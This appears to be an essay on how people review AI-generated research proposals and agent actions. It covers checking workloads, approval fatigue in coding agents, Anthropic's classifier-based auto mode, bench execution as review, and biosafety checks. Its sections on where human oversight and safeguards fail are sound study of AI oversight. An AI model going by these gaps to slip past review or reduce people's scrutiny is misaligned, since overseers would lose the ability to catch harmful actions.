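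### How scientists use the time that AI saves

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech research group, combines a survey of more than 600 scientists, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they mostly put the time back into research. General models helped with analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, while specialised models helped make predictions and generate data. Physical experimentation and validation remained slow.

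*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 per cent of the scientists in the survey said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time with AI, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter.

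If each of them saved seven hours a week, a tenth of that would be 42 minutes and a quarter would be an hour and 45 minutes. More than half would then spend at most an hour and 45 minutes a week checking everything an AI gave them, including summaries and code. That is enough time to read a protocol carefully twice, at 45 minutes per reading. The estimate is rough because people who save more than average have more time to check, and all the figures are self-reported. Hall also notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

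Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a research plan for ChatGPT and surveyed 251 of them. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, about 45 per cent of those surveyed said that having to check or correct answers limited the value of AI. Respondents also estimated that they finished research tasks almost twice as fast with it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates, since people are bad at judging their own productivity.

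People who feel that checking reduces their gains have a reason to check less. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that research incentives reward speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigour. They also cite a 2025 survey in which only 27 per cent of researchers thought they had adequate training in the tools.

The backlog might help, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test has to choose among them, and nobody needs to check a proposal that is never tested. The checking workload depends on how many proposals the laboratory carries out, and manual bench work keeps that number low. Someone whose experiments each take 16 hours of bench work can do two or three a week, and reading the plans at 45 minutes each takes about two hours. Time for checking runs short when proposals take almost no effort to carry out, as with searches and analyses, or when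 robots do the bench work.

### More proposals than anyone can read

Suppose an AI gives a research group 100 proposals a week, a proper check takes 45 minutes, and the group has 10 hours a week for checking. It can check about 13 proposals. If it carries out the other 87 anyway, it will catch only about 4 per cent of all faults, even if its reviewers notice 30 per cent of the faults in what they read and act on all of them. Journal reviewers noticed planted errors at about that 30 per cent rate.

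The group could instead give every proposal six minutes, roughly what the oncologists in the Co-Scientist leukaemia study had for each drug. That would be better if a six-minute reading caught more than 4 per cent of faults. It probably would for slips, but that is doubtful for errors of reasoning. The group could also pick the 13 riskiest proposals, if it could identify them without reading them closely.

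Real systems reach comparable volumes. The last column below is based on 45 minutes of review per item, which is a low estimate for a whole research paper.

| System | Output | Time to check all of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots | 480 plate designs in six months | 360 hours, or about 14 a week |
| FARS | 166 papers in 417 hours | About 125 hours, or 50 a week |
| Kosmos | 75 to 100 claims in a run of up to 12 hours | 56 to 75 hours for each run |

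Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and works by itself until it has written three or four reports of about 25 claims each. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 166 data analyses, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Allowing two hours per analysis and 15 minutes per paper, they estimate that a run saves a scientist about 707 hours, or four months of full-time work. A scientist would need roughly the same time to redo the run as a check.

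A reviewer does not have to redo all of the system's work. Each claim links to the code or paper behind it, and each report rests on eight or nine of the system's roughly 200 separate tasks. Repeating only the tasks behind the reports, at two hours each, would still take 48 to 72 hours.

Scientists checking these claims would have real errors to find. Mitchener and colleagues asked independent scientists to assess 102 statements from three reports without seeing the supporting code or citations. The scientists confirmed 79.4 per cent. At that rate, a typical run would contain 15 to 21 inaccurate claims, with nothing to distinguish them from the accurate ones. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for statements that interpreted the results. A scientist deciding what to test next would probably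 rely most on the interpretations.

Scientists cannot intervene in Kosmos between cycles, so they can begin their review only when the run is over. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, expects that researchers will routinely start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses their agents ran overnight.

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, call manual inspection of AI-written papers increasingly impractical. Their software displays a whole collection of these papers at once so that people can decide which to read closely. It relies partly on scores and comments from an automated reviewer. When they tried it on the first 103 papers from FARS, about three-quarters scored between 5 and 6, so the scores alone singled out few papers. If the automated reviewer missed a fault, that fault would not draw anyone's attention to the paper.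 Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers may make errors similar to those of the systems they assess.

Scientists have also begun to use AI for ordinary reviewing. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the academics in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid it. The study does not show whether they did so because they were short of time.

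At Ginkgo, one person could have read every plate design in about 14 hours a week, or about 20 in the last two months, when the pace rose to about 27 plates a week. Instead, Smith and colleagues left the checking to software. They had GPT-5 write twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed the filter, and then chose among those that passed. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing the part of a senior scientist, criticised and scored the designs. In the next two, the team chose at random, and in the last, the team scored GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. The senior-scientist scores were not obviously useful, since some of the best reactions came from designs with low scores.

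This was probably the right decision for that project. Reading all 480 designs would have taken 360 hours and prevented two wasted plates at most. Smith and colleagues also say that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost in such a laboratory. After GPT-5 overfilled one plate, they added a rule to the filter to prevent this from happening again. Such a rule works as well on the thousandth design as on the first, but it catches only errors that someone has anticipated, and the second flawed plate later got past the filter.

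GPT-5 also kept a laboratory notebook, and the staff read at least some of it. In early entries, GPT-5 criticised the large differences between repeats of the same reaction. The staff tested the stock solutions by hand, changed several of them, and brought the typical variation within a plate down to 17 per cent. But GPT-5 also suggested many new reagents across many entries, so the staff asked it to rank them and then bought the ones that were commercially available. In an arrangement like this, a person still approves the purchase, but the system has decided which reagents rank highest.

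### Do slow, costly experiments get a closer look?

People seem likely to check most carefully when an experiment takes a long time. A 45-minute check adds about 5 per cent to an experiment that takes 16 hours of bench work, whereas a five-minute check of a one-minute query takes five times as long as the query.

This shows which checks people can afford. Whether a check is worth making is a different question. In terms of time alone, it pays if

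fault rate × chance of noticing × hours a fault would waste > hours the check takes.

The figures below are invented, and assume that a reader notices 30 per cent of faults and acts on all of them.

| Proposal | Faulty proposals | Time a fault would waste | Time for the check | Average time the check saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-hour experiment | 2% | 16 hours | 45 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 16-hour experiment, worse AI | 20% | 16 hours | 45 minutes | 58 minutes |
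| One-minute query, nothing depends on it | 2% | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Less than a second |
| One-minute query that decides a month's work | 2% | 160 hours | 5 minutes | 58 minutes |

With a good AI, checking the 16-hour experiment takes far more time than it saves, even though it adds only 5 per cent to the work. The query in the last row is the best candidate for a check, because a search that misses the papers reporting a drug's failure could waste a month of a laboratory's time. But the month's work comes later, and when the scientist pastes in the search string, only the minute is visible.

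Time is also a poor measure of danger. A fault that could injure someone or release a microbe justifies a check even if the experiment is quick and cheap.

The evidence on what people do is mixed. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, asking it to clarify, check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This may be because people check harder work more closely. But harder requests probably also get worse answers that need more correction, and answers to difficult questions don't necessarily take more resources to act on.

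Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that laboratory tests are slow and expensive, but in the published projects the delay and expense were not always enough to make people examine each proposal closely before bench work. The oncologists spent about six minutes on each drug before cell experiments that must have taken days, and neither Ginkgo nor the cloning project with Red Queen Bio had people judge each design. The teams had reasons for these choices.

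Coding agents provide a more direct comparison, with the opposite result. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Among developers using Claude through the company's public interface, people had some form of oversight over 87 per cent of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks involve long chains of actions, so people may sensibly check the result instead of each action, unless an action is irreversible.

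None of these studies followed the same scientists through both cheap and expensive proposals, so the idea that scientists check expensive proposals more carefully is still a guess. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that lack of time is a poor excuse for not reading the plan of a long manual experiment.

### What happens after fifty prompts

Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, are the largest body of evidence on how people respond to a stream of AI proposals. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic says users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they have a lot of practice answering these prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of prompts, and uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

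Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of commands. Most of the commands were probably safe, as the company says, and a high approval rate proves little unless we know how many were unsafe. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 39 per cent is mildly encouraging because an AI-proposed experiment is more like a plan than a single command. Plans arrive less often and are written to be read, and rejecting one early wastes little work. But many people probably reject a plan because they want something different, and Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were the faulty ones.

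To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even when approved. Testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent.

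Anthropic ran the same commands through a classifier, a program that evaluates each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The advantage may be smaller in real use, since the commands in this test were meant to be obvious. In an earlier test on 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted inside the company, the classifier let 17 per cent through. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

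Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare people who saw it early with others who saw it late. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show it. If the timing depended on how fast people worked, the late group would contain more people who clicked through quickly from the start, and the effect of repetition would be smaller than the gap suggests.

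Anthropic designed the test and had a commercial reason to show that manual approval achieves little. It was justifying its decision to start new sessions on several of its plans in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, the classifier makes most of the decisions that users used to make. Anthropic also said that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

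The low catch rate probably overstates how careless developers are with their own work. A tester who approves a destructive command in somebody else's temporary environment risks nothing and may reasonably think that deleting files there does no harm. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even a developer who caught three times as many destructive commands would still miss most of them.

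Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who use auto mode may do different work, the sample included only flagged sessions, and a language model judged the harm.

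By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created rules that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These users had stopped reviewing commands one by one, which is different from reviewing each one carelessly.

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that new users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that beginners seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks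 wrong.

That is plausible, but an interruption is not always a correction. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow or had stalled. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, also notes that the program required manual approval by default. Part of the rise may come from users who always wanted more independence and eventually changed the setting.

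The two sets of figures show different effects of repetition. The drop within a session looks like fatigue, which a night's sleep might cure. The change over hundreds of sessions looks more like growing trust, which lasts. Trust could affect any reviewer, but fatigue may matter little to a biologist who receives two protocols a week and could matter a lot to someone who approves hundreds of database searches in an afternoon.

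Growing trust may also be reasonable, at least as far as the person can tell. Suppose that a month's work depends on each protocol, a check takes 45 minutes and a reader notices 30 per cent of faults. By the formula above, checking saves time only if more than about 1.6 per cent of proposals are faulty. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, estimates the chance of a fault after *n* proposals without one as 1/(*n* + 2). After 62 sound proposals in a row, the estimate is 1.6 per cent, and a scientist who cared only about time would stop checking.

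The weakness is in the phrase "without one", because the scientist knows only that nobody has noticed a fault. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are faulty, the laboratory catches 12 per cent of faulty proposals, as in the earlier example, and nothing in the experiment reveals a fault. There is then about a 70 per cent chance that nobody notices a fault in 60 proposals, although on average three of them would be faulty.

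## What running an experiment reveals that reading the plan does not

Running an experiment often reveals faults that nobody noticed in the plan, which is the best remaining argument for having people do it. Working through a protocol by hand is one way of examining it, because the person has to find every reagent, keep to every timing and look at what is in the tube. The argument is good for faults that stop an experiment from working but poor for experiments that work and should never have begun. Nobody appears to have compared how many faults scientists find by reading AI protocols with how many they find by running them, so the evidence comes from individual projects, one trial with novices and a medical case.

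### What people find at the bench

Google DeepMind says base models lack tacit knowledge, which it describes as craft that is hard to put into words and takes years of practice and failure to build up, such as knowing how to get a cell line to grow. Ross King, who created the first robot scientist in 2009 according to Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), agrees. He complains that AI-written protocols seem to include every step but still need a person to judge and repair them.

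张 describes a July 2026 test in which researchers asked Biomni, a system made by the start-up Phylo, to design an experiment that would insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid. Biomni chose the sequence, worked out how to assemble the pieces, planned the bacterial culture and proposed a way to check the result. It left people only the bench work, where situations come up that nobody can plan for.

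Timing is a simple example. Suppose a protocol has 24 tubes, each of which must react for exactly five minutes before the executor adds a reagent to stop the reaction. Starting or stopping each reaction takes 30 seconds. By the time the executor has started the tenth tube, the first is due for its stopping reagent and 14 tubes have yet to be started. This problem is easy to miss on paper. Anyone who has done such work would split the tubes into batches.

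An executor can make discoveries like this at several points, and some come too late to prevent harm.

| Stage of the work | What the executor may find | Can he or she still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering materials | A reagent that the laboratory lacks, or a hazard label on a bottle | Yes |
| Planning the day | Steps that overlap or take too long | Yes |
| Mixing and waiting | Unexpected heat, gas, colour or clumping | Sometimes |
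| First readings | A failed control, or repeats that disagree | Rarely, if the material itself is dangerous |
| Final result | An effect that is missing or implausibly large | No, except by not relying on the result |

Suppose people catch 12 of 100 faulty proposals by reading them. Preparing the experiments exposes 22 of the other 88, and running them exposes 33 of the remaining 66. The laboratory would then have found 67 of the faulty proposals but stopped only 34 of the experiments before they started. All 67 count if the main worry is a false conclusion, but only the 34 count if it is a danger that arises as soon as the work begins.

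Novices may find less than this, even while gathering materials, because a missing reagent stops the work but a wrong one that is in stock may not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants received goals but no protocols, and chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. In the cloning task, the language models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who could use the models requested their first materials sooner than those who had only the internet, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

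Bench work changed what the participants thought of the models. Between the second week and the eighth, those who used the models came to believe that they were getting less help from them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the change probably reflects the models' abilities and not just the difficulty of the tasks. This is fairly good evidence that carrying out experiments teaches people something about an AI's advice. But the participants took weeks to learn this, and what they learned was about the models in general, so they could not have used it to tell which step of the next protocol was wrong.

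A failed experiment is also hard to interpret. Le Cong, a Stanford geneticist, told GEN about a 2016 survey in which about 70 per cent of some 1,500 scientists said they had failed to replicate other people's experiments, and half said they had failed to replicate their own. He attributes this to details such as a skipped step, a different temperature or a slightly different protein. If sound protocols fail this often, people whose experiments fail have good reason to suspect their own technique before the plan, especially if they are new to the work.

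Some signs of trouble can also be detected without a person at the bench. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a jammed rack, a spill or an empty supply halts the robots at A-Lab in Berkeley and alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. LabOS, a system that Cong helped to develop, connects AI agents to smart glasses that monitor the bench, and warns the wearer when an experiment departs from what was expected. People remain in control, but those expectations come largely from the AI. LabOS would presumably help much more with a pipetting mistake than with a wrong volume in the plan itself.

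### The scientist who knew what the column meant

The Stanford geneticist's correction of Kosmos was closer to expert review than to learning by doing, because Kosmos ran the analysis. The geneticist spotted the ignored column by knowing what it was for, and could have made the same correction beforehand if Kosmos had listed the columns it planned to use. Having the output probably helped, since it is easier to notice that an expected difference is missing from results than that a column is missing from a plan.

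*The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports a similar experience. Ai2's system AutoDiscovery suggested hypotheses to cancer researchers that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. It became much more useful once the researchers added their knowledge of the field. Here too, the analyses had run without trouble, and people needed to know the biology to recognise the implausible hypotheses because nothing in the statistics distinguished them.

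In another case that Ai2 describes, a researcher used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers, and it flagged an error in one of them. He investigated, decided that the system was right and asked the journal to retract the paper. Running the algorithms exposed a fault that he, and presumably the journal's reviewers, had missed. This supports the idea that running an experiment is a way of examining it, but not that a person has to run it, although he still had to investigate the criticism before acting on it.

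### Overruling an algorithm's choice of experiments

If handling an experiment's results gives people useful judgement, their choices should improve on an algorithm's. Duros, Grizou and colleagues tested this in *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (2019) by searching for the conditions under which a very large wheel-shaped molecule, made mostly of molybdenum, cerium and oxygen, would crystallise. In each round, an algorithm used the results so far to list 20 experiments, a chemist picked 10 of them, and an automated platform ran those. Each team did 10 rounds, or 100 experiments.

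Duros and colleagues then trained a model on the data from each run and measured how often it correctly predicted whether crystals would form. A model trained on the starting data alone was right 66.5 per cent of the time.

| Who chose the 100 experiments | Runs | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists alone | 2 | 66.3% |
| Algorithm alone | 2 | 71.8% |
| Algorithm listed 20, chemist picked 10 | 3 | 75.6% |

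The model ended up no better than it started when the chemists chose experiments unaided, but their choices from the algorithm's list coincided with the best result. Duros and colleagues tested the model on 989 experiments, so the teams' lead over the algorithm is about 38 more correct predictions. In the group's earlier study of the same compound, chemists alone reached 77.1 per cent and the algorithm 82.4 per cent. The chemists therefore seem to have been more useful for choosing experiments from a list than for coming up with their own.

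This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three team runs. The algorithm also had to produce a longer list for the teams than it needed when run alone. Duros and colleagues did not compare the chemists' picks with 10 picked at random from the same 20, so some of the gain could have come from the longer list.

The chemists reasoned that too little acid would prevent the reaction they wanted and too much of the reducing agent would push it too far. But their stated reasons did not always match their choices. One said that the amount of perchloric acid was an important guide, but chose experiments spread fairly evenly across the range. Another mentioned only the ratio of molybdenum to cerium, but made choices much like the first chemist's. Asking executors why they accepted a proposal may therefore give an incomplete account of how they chose.

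The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. The chemists had to reject exactly half of every list, so each rejection meant only that another experiment looked more informative. None of the proposals had been deliberately made faulty. A machine did the bench work, so the chemists learned from running the experiments only whether crystals had appeared.

Later systems give people a say while the experiment is still running. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New system combines human, artificial intelligence to improve experimentation* describes one of the lab's own, in which an algorithm shows researchers its early observations and they vote on whether it should look for more of the same or change course. This makes better use of what people notice during a run than having them choose from a list beforehand. But they are still judging which data are interesting, so they may vote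 to continue a dangerous experiment because its data interest them.

Other laboratories are moving away from this arrangement. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. The laboratory is built around a robot called Eve, and the researchers have added language models and automated reasoning to it. The system identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with minimal human intervention, so people have few chances to notice anything at the bench.

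### Newcomers who followed a good plan

The two newcomers to gene editing who used CRISPR-GPT did well on their first attempt. One knocked out four genes, with an editing efficiency of about 80 per cent for each. The other switched on two genes, with efficiencies of up to 56.5 and 90.2 per cent. One could naturally take this as evidence that people can safely follow an AI's protocol without much understanding.

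The two successes show that the plans were good and that the researchers had the manual skill to carry them out. Qu and colleagues did not give either researcher a faulty plan, so nobody knows whether they would have caught one. Two successes are also weak evidence that such plans are reliable. If only half of such projects worked on the first attempt, both would still succeed a quarter of the time.

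CRISPR-GPT also took over decisions that the newcomers might have learned from making. One of its components responds to each step on the user's behalf, and the user can watch and correct it. In the knockout experiment, the system helped to choose the editing enzyme, designed the guides (short RNA molecules that direct the enzyme to a gene), and wrote the protocols. The researcher then uploaded the sequencing data, and the system analysed them and emailed back a report. A mistaken idea about what counted as success could have affected both the design and the analysis. To the project's credit, the researcher also treated the cells with a signal that normally makes lung cancer cells more mobile, and cells lacking either of two of the genes responded much less.

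People with less laboratory experience and less specialised help did far worse. In the novice trial, only 4 of the 77 people with access to language models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The models did help people get further, as those who used them were ahead at 21 of 22 stages. Of those people, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

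The low completion rate suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge makes it hard for people to carry out plans they don't understand. That difficulty offers some protection against misuse, but it is not review, because it stopped people from finishing good plans as well as bad ones. It would also shrink as the instructions improved. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

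### What a good result says about the plan

An experiment can test its hypothesis well and still reveal little about whether it was wise or safe to run. Suppose a plan is meant to find out whether a reaction goes faster under pressure in a sealed vessel. The reaction does go faster, and the vessel holds. If the vessel had a 5 per cent chance of bursting on each run, ten runs in a row would still pass without incident about 60 per cent of the time, and they could yield excellent measurements of the reaction's speed.

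An experiment can also produce a good measurement and still be a poor test of the hypothesis. Qu and colleagues cite a cancer study in which many highly ranked guides edited the DNA efficiently but had no biological effect, because they hit parts of the gene that the protein didn't need. The researchers had to design guides for the essential parts by hand. An executor who measured only how much of the DNA had changed would have counted the experiment a success.

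*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the quality of a proposal, its execution and the physical confirmation of the result as separate responsibilities. One of its examples, the system ChemAgents, physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks, then a seventh in a new laboratory. This showed that the system could do the prescribed work, but confirming that it had made the right products would have required independent tests.

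In mathematics, a computer can often check a proposed solution almost at once and at negligible cost. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and costly, and that each one settles only part of the question. A laboratory that relies on results to expose bad proposals may therefore carry out several more bad proposals before the first result comes back.

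Qu and colleagues designed CRISPR-GPT to check for danger before an experiment is run. It stops if a request involves human germline cells, which pass changes on to children, or dangerous viruses. For other human tissue, it displays a warning with a link to an international call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, and prompts users to confirm that they understand the risks and have read the guidelines. These checks come at the right time, but a newcomer can give that confirmation without reading the guidelines.

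### A man who replaced his table salt

The clearest case of harm from an experiment run after consulting an AI comes from outside the laboratory. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided, as a personal experiment, to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and took it for three months.

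Bromide builds up in the body and causes bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early twentieth century, when many medicines contained bromide. The man became paranoid, hallucinated and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered with treatment.

Few executors could have been better motivated to check, since he was the only person at risk. He could also stop at any time, and he had looked into the subject before he began. He had recently noticed acne, small red growths on his skin, tiredness, poor sleep, unsteadiness and thirst, but he reported them to the doctors only after he had begun to improve. Someone who knew about bromism would have seen these as signs to stop, but without that knowledge they could have been almost anything. By the end, the poison had also damaged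 the judgement he needed to interpret them.

Even the hospital's blood test was misleading at first. It showed too much chloride in a man who had tried to give up chloride, because large amounts of bromide register as chloride on that kind of test. An amateur might have concluded that he needed a stricter diet. The doctors saw that the result did not fit with his normal sodium, consulted poison specialists and worked out the cause.

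It is uncertain how far ChatGPT was to blame. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the conversation, and they think the suggestion to swap chloride for bromide was probably meant for something else, such as cleaning. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. When Live Science asked about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI referred to its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on the output as a sole source, so the company expects users to review the output themselves.

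The man was not a scientist, and a trained chemist would have been much less likely to eat sodium bromide. But scientists also work outside their specialities, and some dangers take longer than three months to appear. The case matters for Cong's argument that a rogue AI is unlikely to cause physical harm because it would need a human accomplice to make and release something like a virus. Cong also suspects that people trust AI too much. If they do, someone could become an accomplice without knowing it. Cong mentions other safeguards, including inspections and quality control, but these are manufacturing requirements, and a research laboratory may have nothing as strict.

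### When everything goes smoothly

People re-examine a plan when something goes wrong, so its faults go unnoticed when the experiment runs smoothly. At A-Lab, a spill stops the robots, but a doubtful claim that a material is new does not. Outside researchers were the ones who questioned the claims in the laboratory's 2023 paper.

A smooth run is some evidence that a plan is sound, but how much depends on how often faulty plans also run smoothly. Suppose 10 per cent of a laboratory's protocols contain a serious fault. Sound protocols work the first time in 70 per cent of cases, and faulty ones appear to work in 50 per cent, because the fault does not always affect the reading. After a run that works, the chance that the protocol is faulty falls only to about 7 per cent. After a run that fails, it rises only to about 16 per cent, so the executor would usually be right to suspect technique or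 bad luck.

Better AI systems will probably write protocols that fail less often. That is good for research, but it gives the people running the experiments fewer reasons to re-examine a plan, and a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones that do not disrupt the run. The novices who used language models for eight weeks lost some trust in them after many failures. The two newcomers who used CRISPR-GPT saw their experiments work the first time, and would presumably have followed its next plan at least as readily.

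## How to make execution include review, and how to measure it

A laboratory can do several things to make executors more likely to catch a faulty proposal. Most of these measures help with only one or two of the three steps (looking, noticing and acting), and the evidence for them comes mainly from other kinds of work. How much a laboratory needs them depends on what other checks a proposal goes through before the experiment is run.

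### The checks that already exist

In biology, four checks can stop an experiment without the executor's help. The table follows American practice, and the waiting times are rough estimates.

| Check | What it examines | When | How long it takes | If the experiment changes each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the laboratory | Risks, containment, staff training | Before the work and during it | As long as he or she chooses to spend | Can see every round |
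| Biosafety committee | Risks to staff, the public and the environment | Before the work, then at least every three years | Often weeks, if it meets monthly | Reviews changes that could affect the risk, if someone reports them |
| Ethics committee | Harm to people or animals, and people's consent | Before the work | Often weeks | Must approve significant changes in advance |
| Supplier | The order, and sometimes the buyer | At purchase | Little extra time, unless an order raises concern | Sees only new orders |

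The entries for the laboratory head and the biosafety committee come from *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026), which contains draft safety rules from the US National Institutes of Health. NIH planned to publish the final version in the autumn. Under the draft, the head of the laboratory assesses the risks first, chooses the containment and safety practices, and supervises the staff. A committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution, then makes its own assessment of how dangerous the organisms are and whether the facilities and staff training are good enough. The committee judges safety, so a harmless but badly designed study could pass.

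One approval can last up to three years and cover many rounds of AI proposals. The head of the laboratory must report any change that might alter the risk, and the committee must approve it before that work begins. This protects against a gradual increase in risk only if the head recognises which changes matter. For organisms with genetic material from several sources, the draft tells reviewers to assume at first that each sequence works as it did in its original host, and to ask whether the combination could be more dangerous than its parts. Someone who did this after a dozen small changes would have a good chance of noticing a growing danger, but a committee that approved the project two years earlier may not do it unless asked.

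Speed is the other difficulty. If a committee that met monthly had to approve each of five rounds separately, the rounds would take at least four months. In OpenAI's cloning project, a cycle took one or two days. Current rules do not let a committee delegate its reviews, but the draft in NIH (2026) would let one member or a small group approve listed types of lower-risk work. The list includes work with plasmids that carry harmless marker genes, so a cloning experiment like GPT-5's would probably qualify. This would shorten the wait, but fewer people would have a chance to notice a fault.

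A separate US policy covers dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a microbe more harmful. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, investigators and their institutions are first responsible for identifying such work. They must then assess its risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks before further review. A series of AI-proposed experiments that accidentally made a microbe more harmful might never enter this process.

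Suppliers see even less of the plan. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying, but they don't see what the buyer does with the material. The man with bromism bought sodium bromide online, and the seller had no obvious way to know that he meant to eat it.

These checks also miss much AI-proposed work. Literature searches and most analyses of existing data need no committee's approval unless they involve information about identifiable people. The NIH draft applies only to institutions that receive NIH money. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI may bring more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories into biology, some working outside the usual safety procedures. In such cases, the person running the experiment may be the only check on it.

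### Judging first, and judging the whole plan

A person who has already decided what a good plan should contain is probably harder to mislead. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on an AI if they had to engage with the task before seeing its answer, though this took more effort. Before opening a protocol, an executor could write down the rough amounts of the main reagents, the controls the experiment needs and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Comparing these notes with the protocol would then help reveal omissions. The geneticist who noticed that Kosmos had ignored a column could do so because they already knew the analysis needed it.

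This mainly helps with noticing, but it also gets the executor to look, because the comparison requires reading the plan. Five minutes of notes for each of two protocols takes only ten minutes a week. Doing the same for 100 database searches would take more than eight hours, so a laboratory would have to reserve the practice for searches that later work depends on.

Newcomers may have nothing useful to write down. Experts may write down the same mistake as the AI, just as some of the Spanish family doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. Still, the notes also show how often people give up their own judgement. If an executor wrote 5 microlitres, the AI proposed 50 and the executor used 50 without asking anyone, the laboratory has a case worth discussing.

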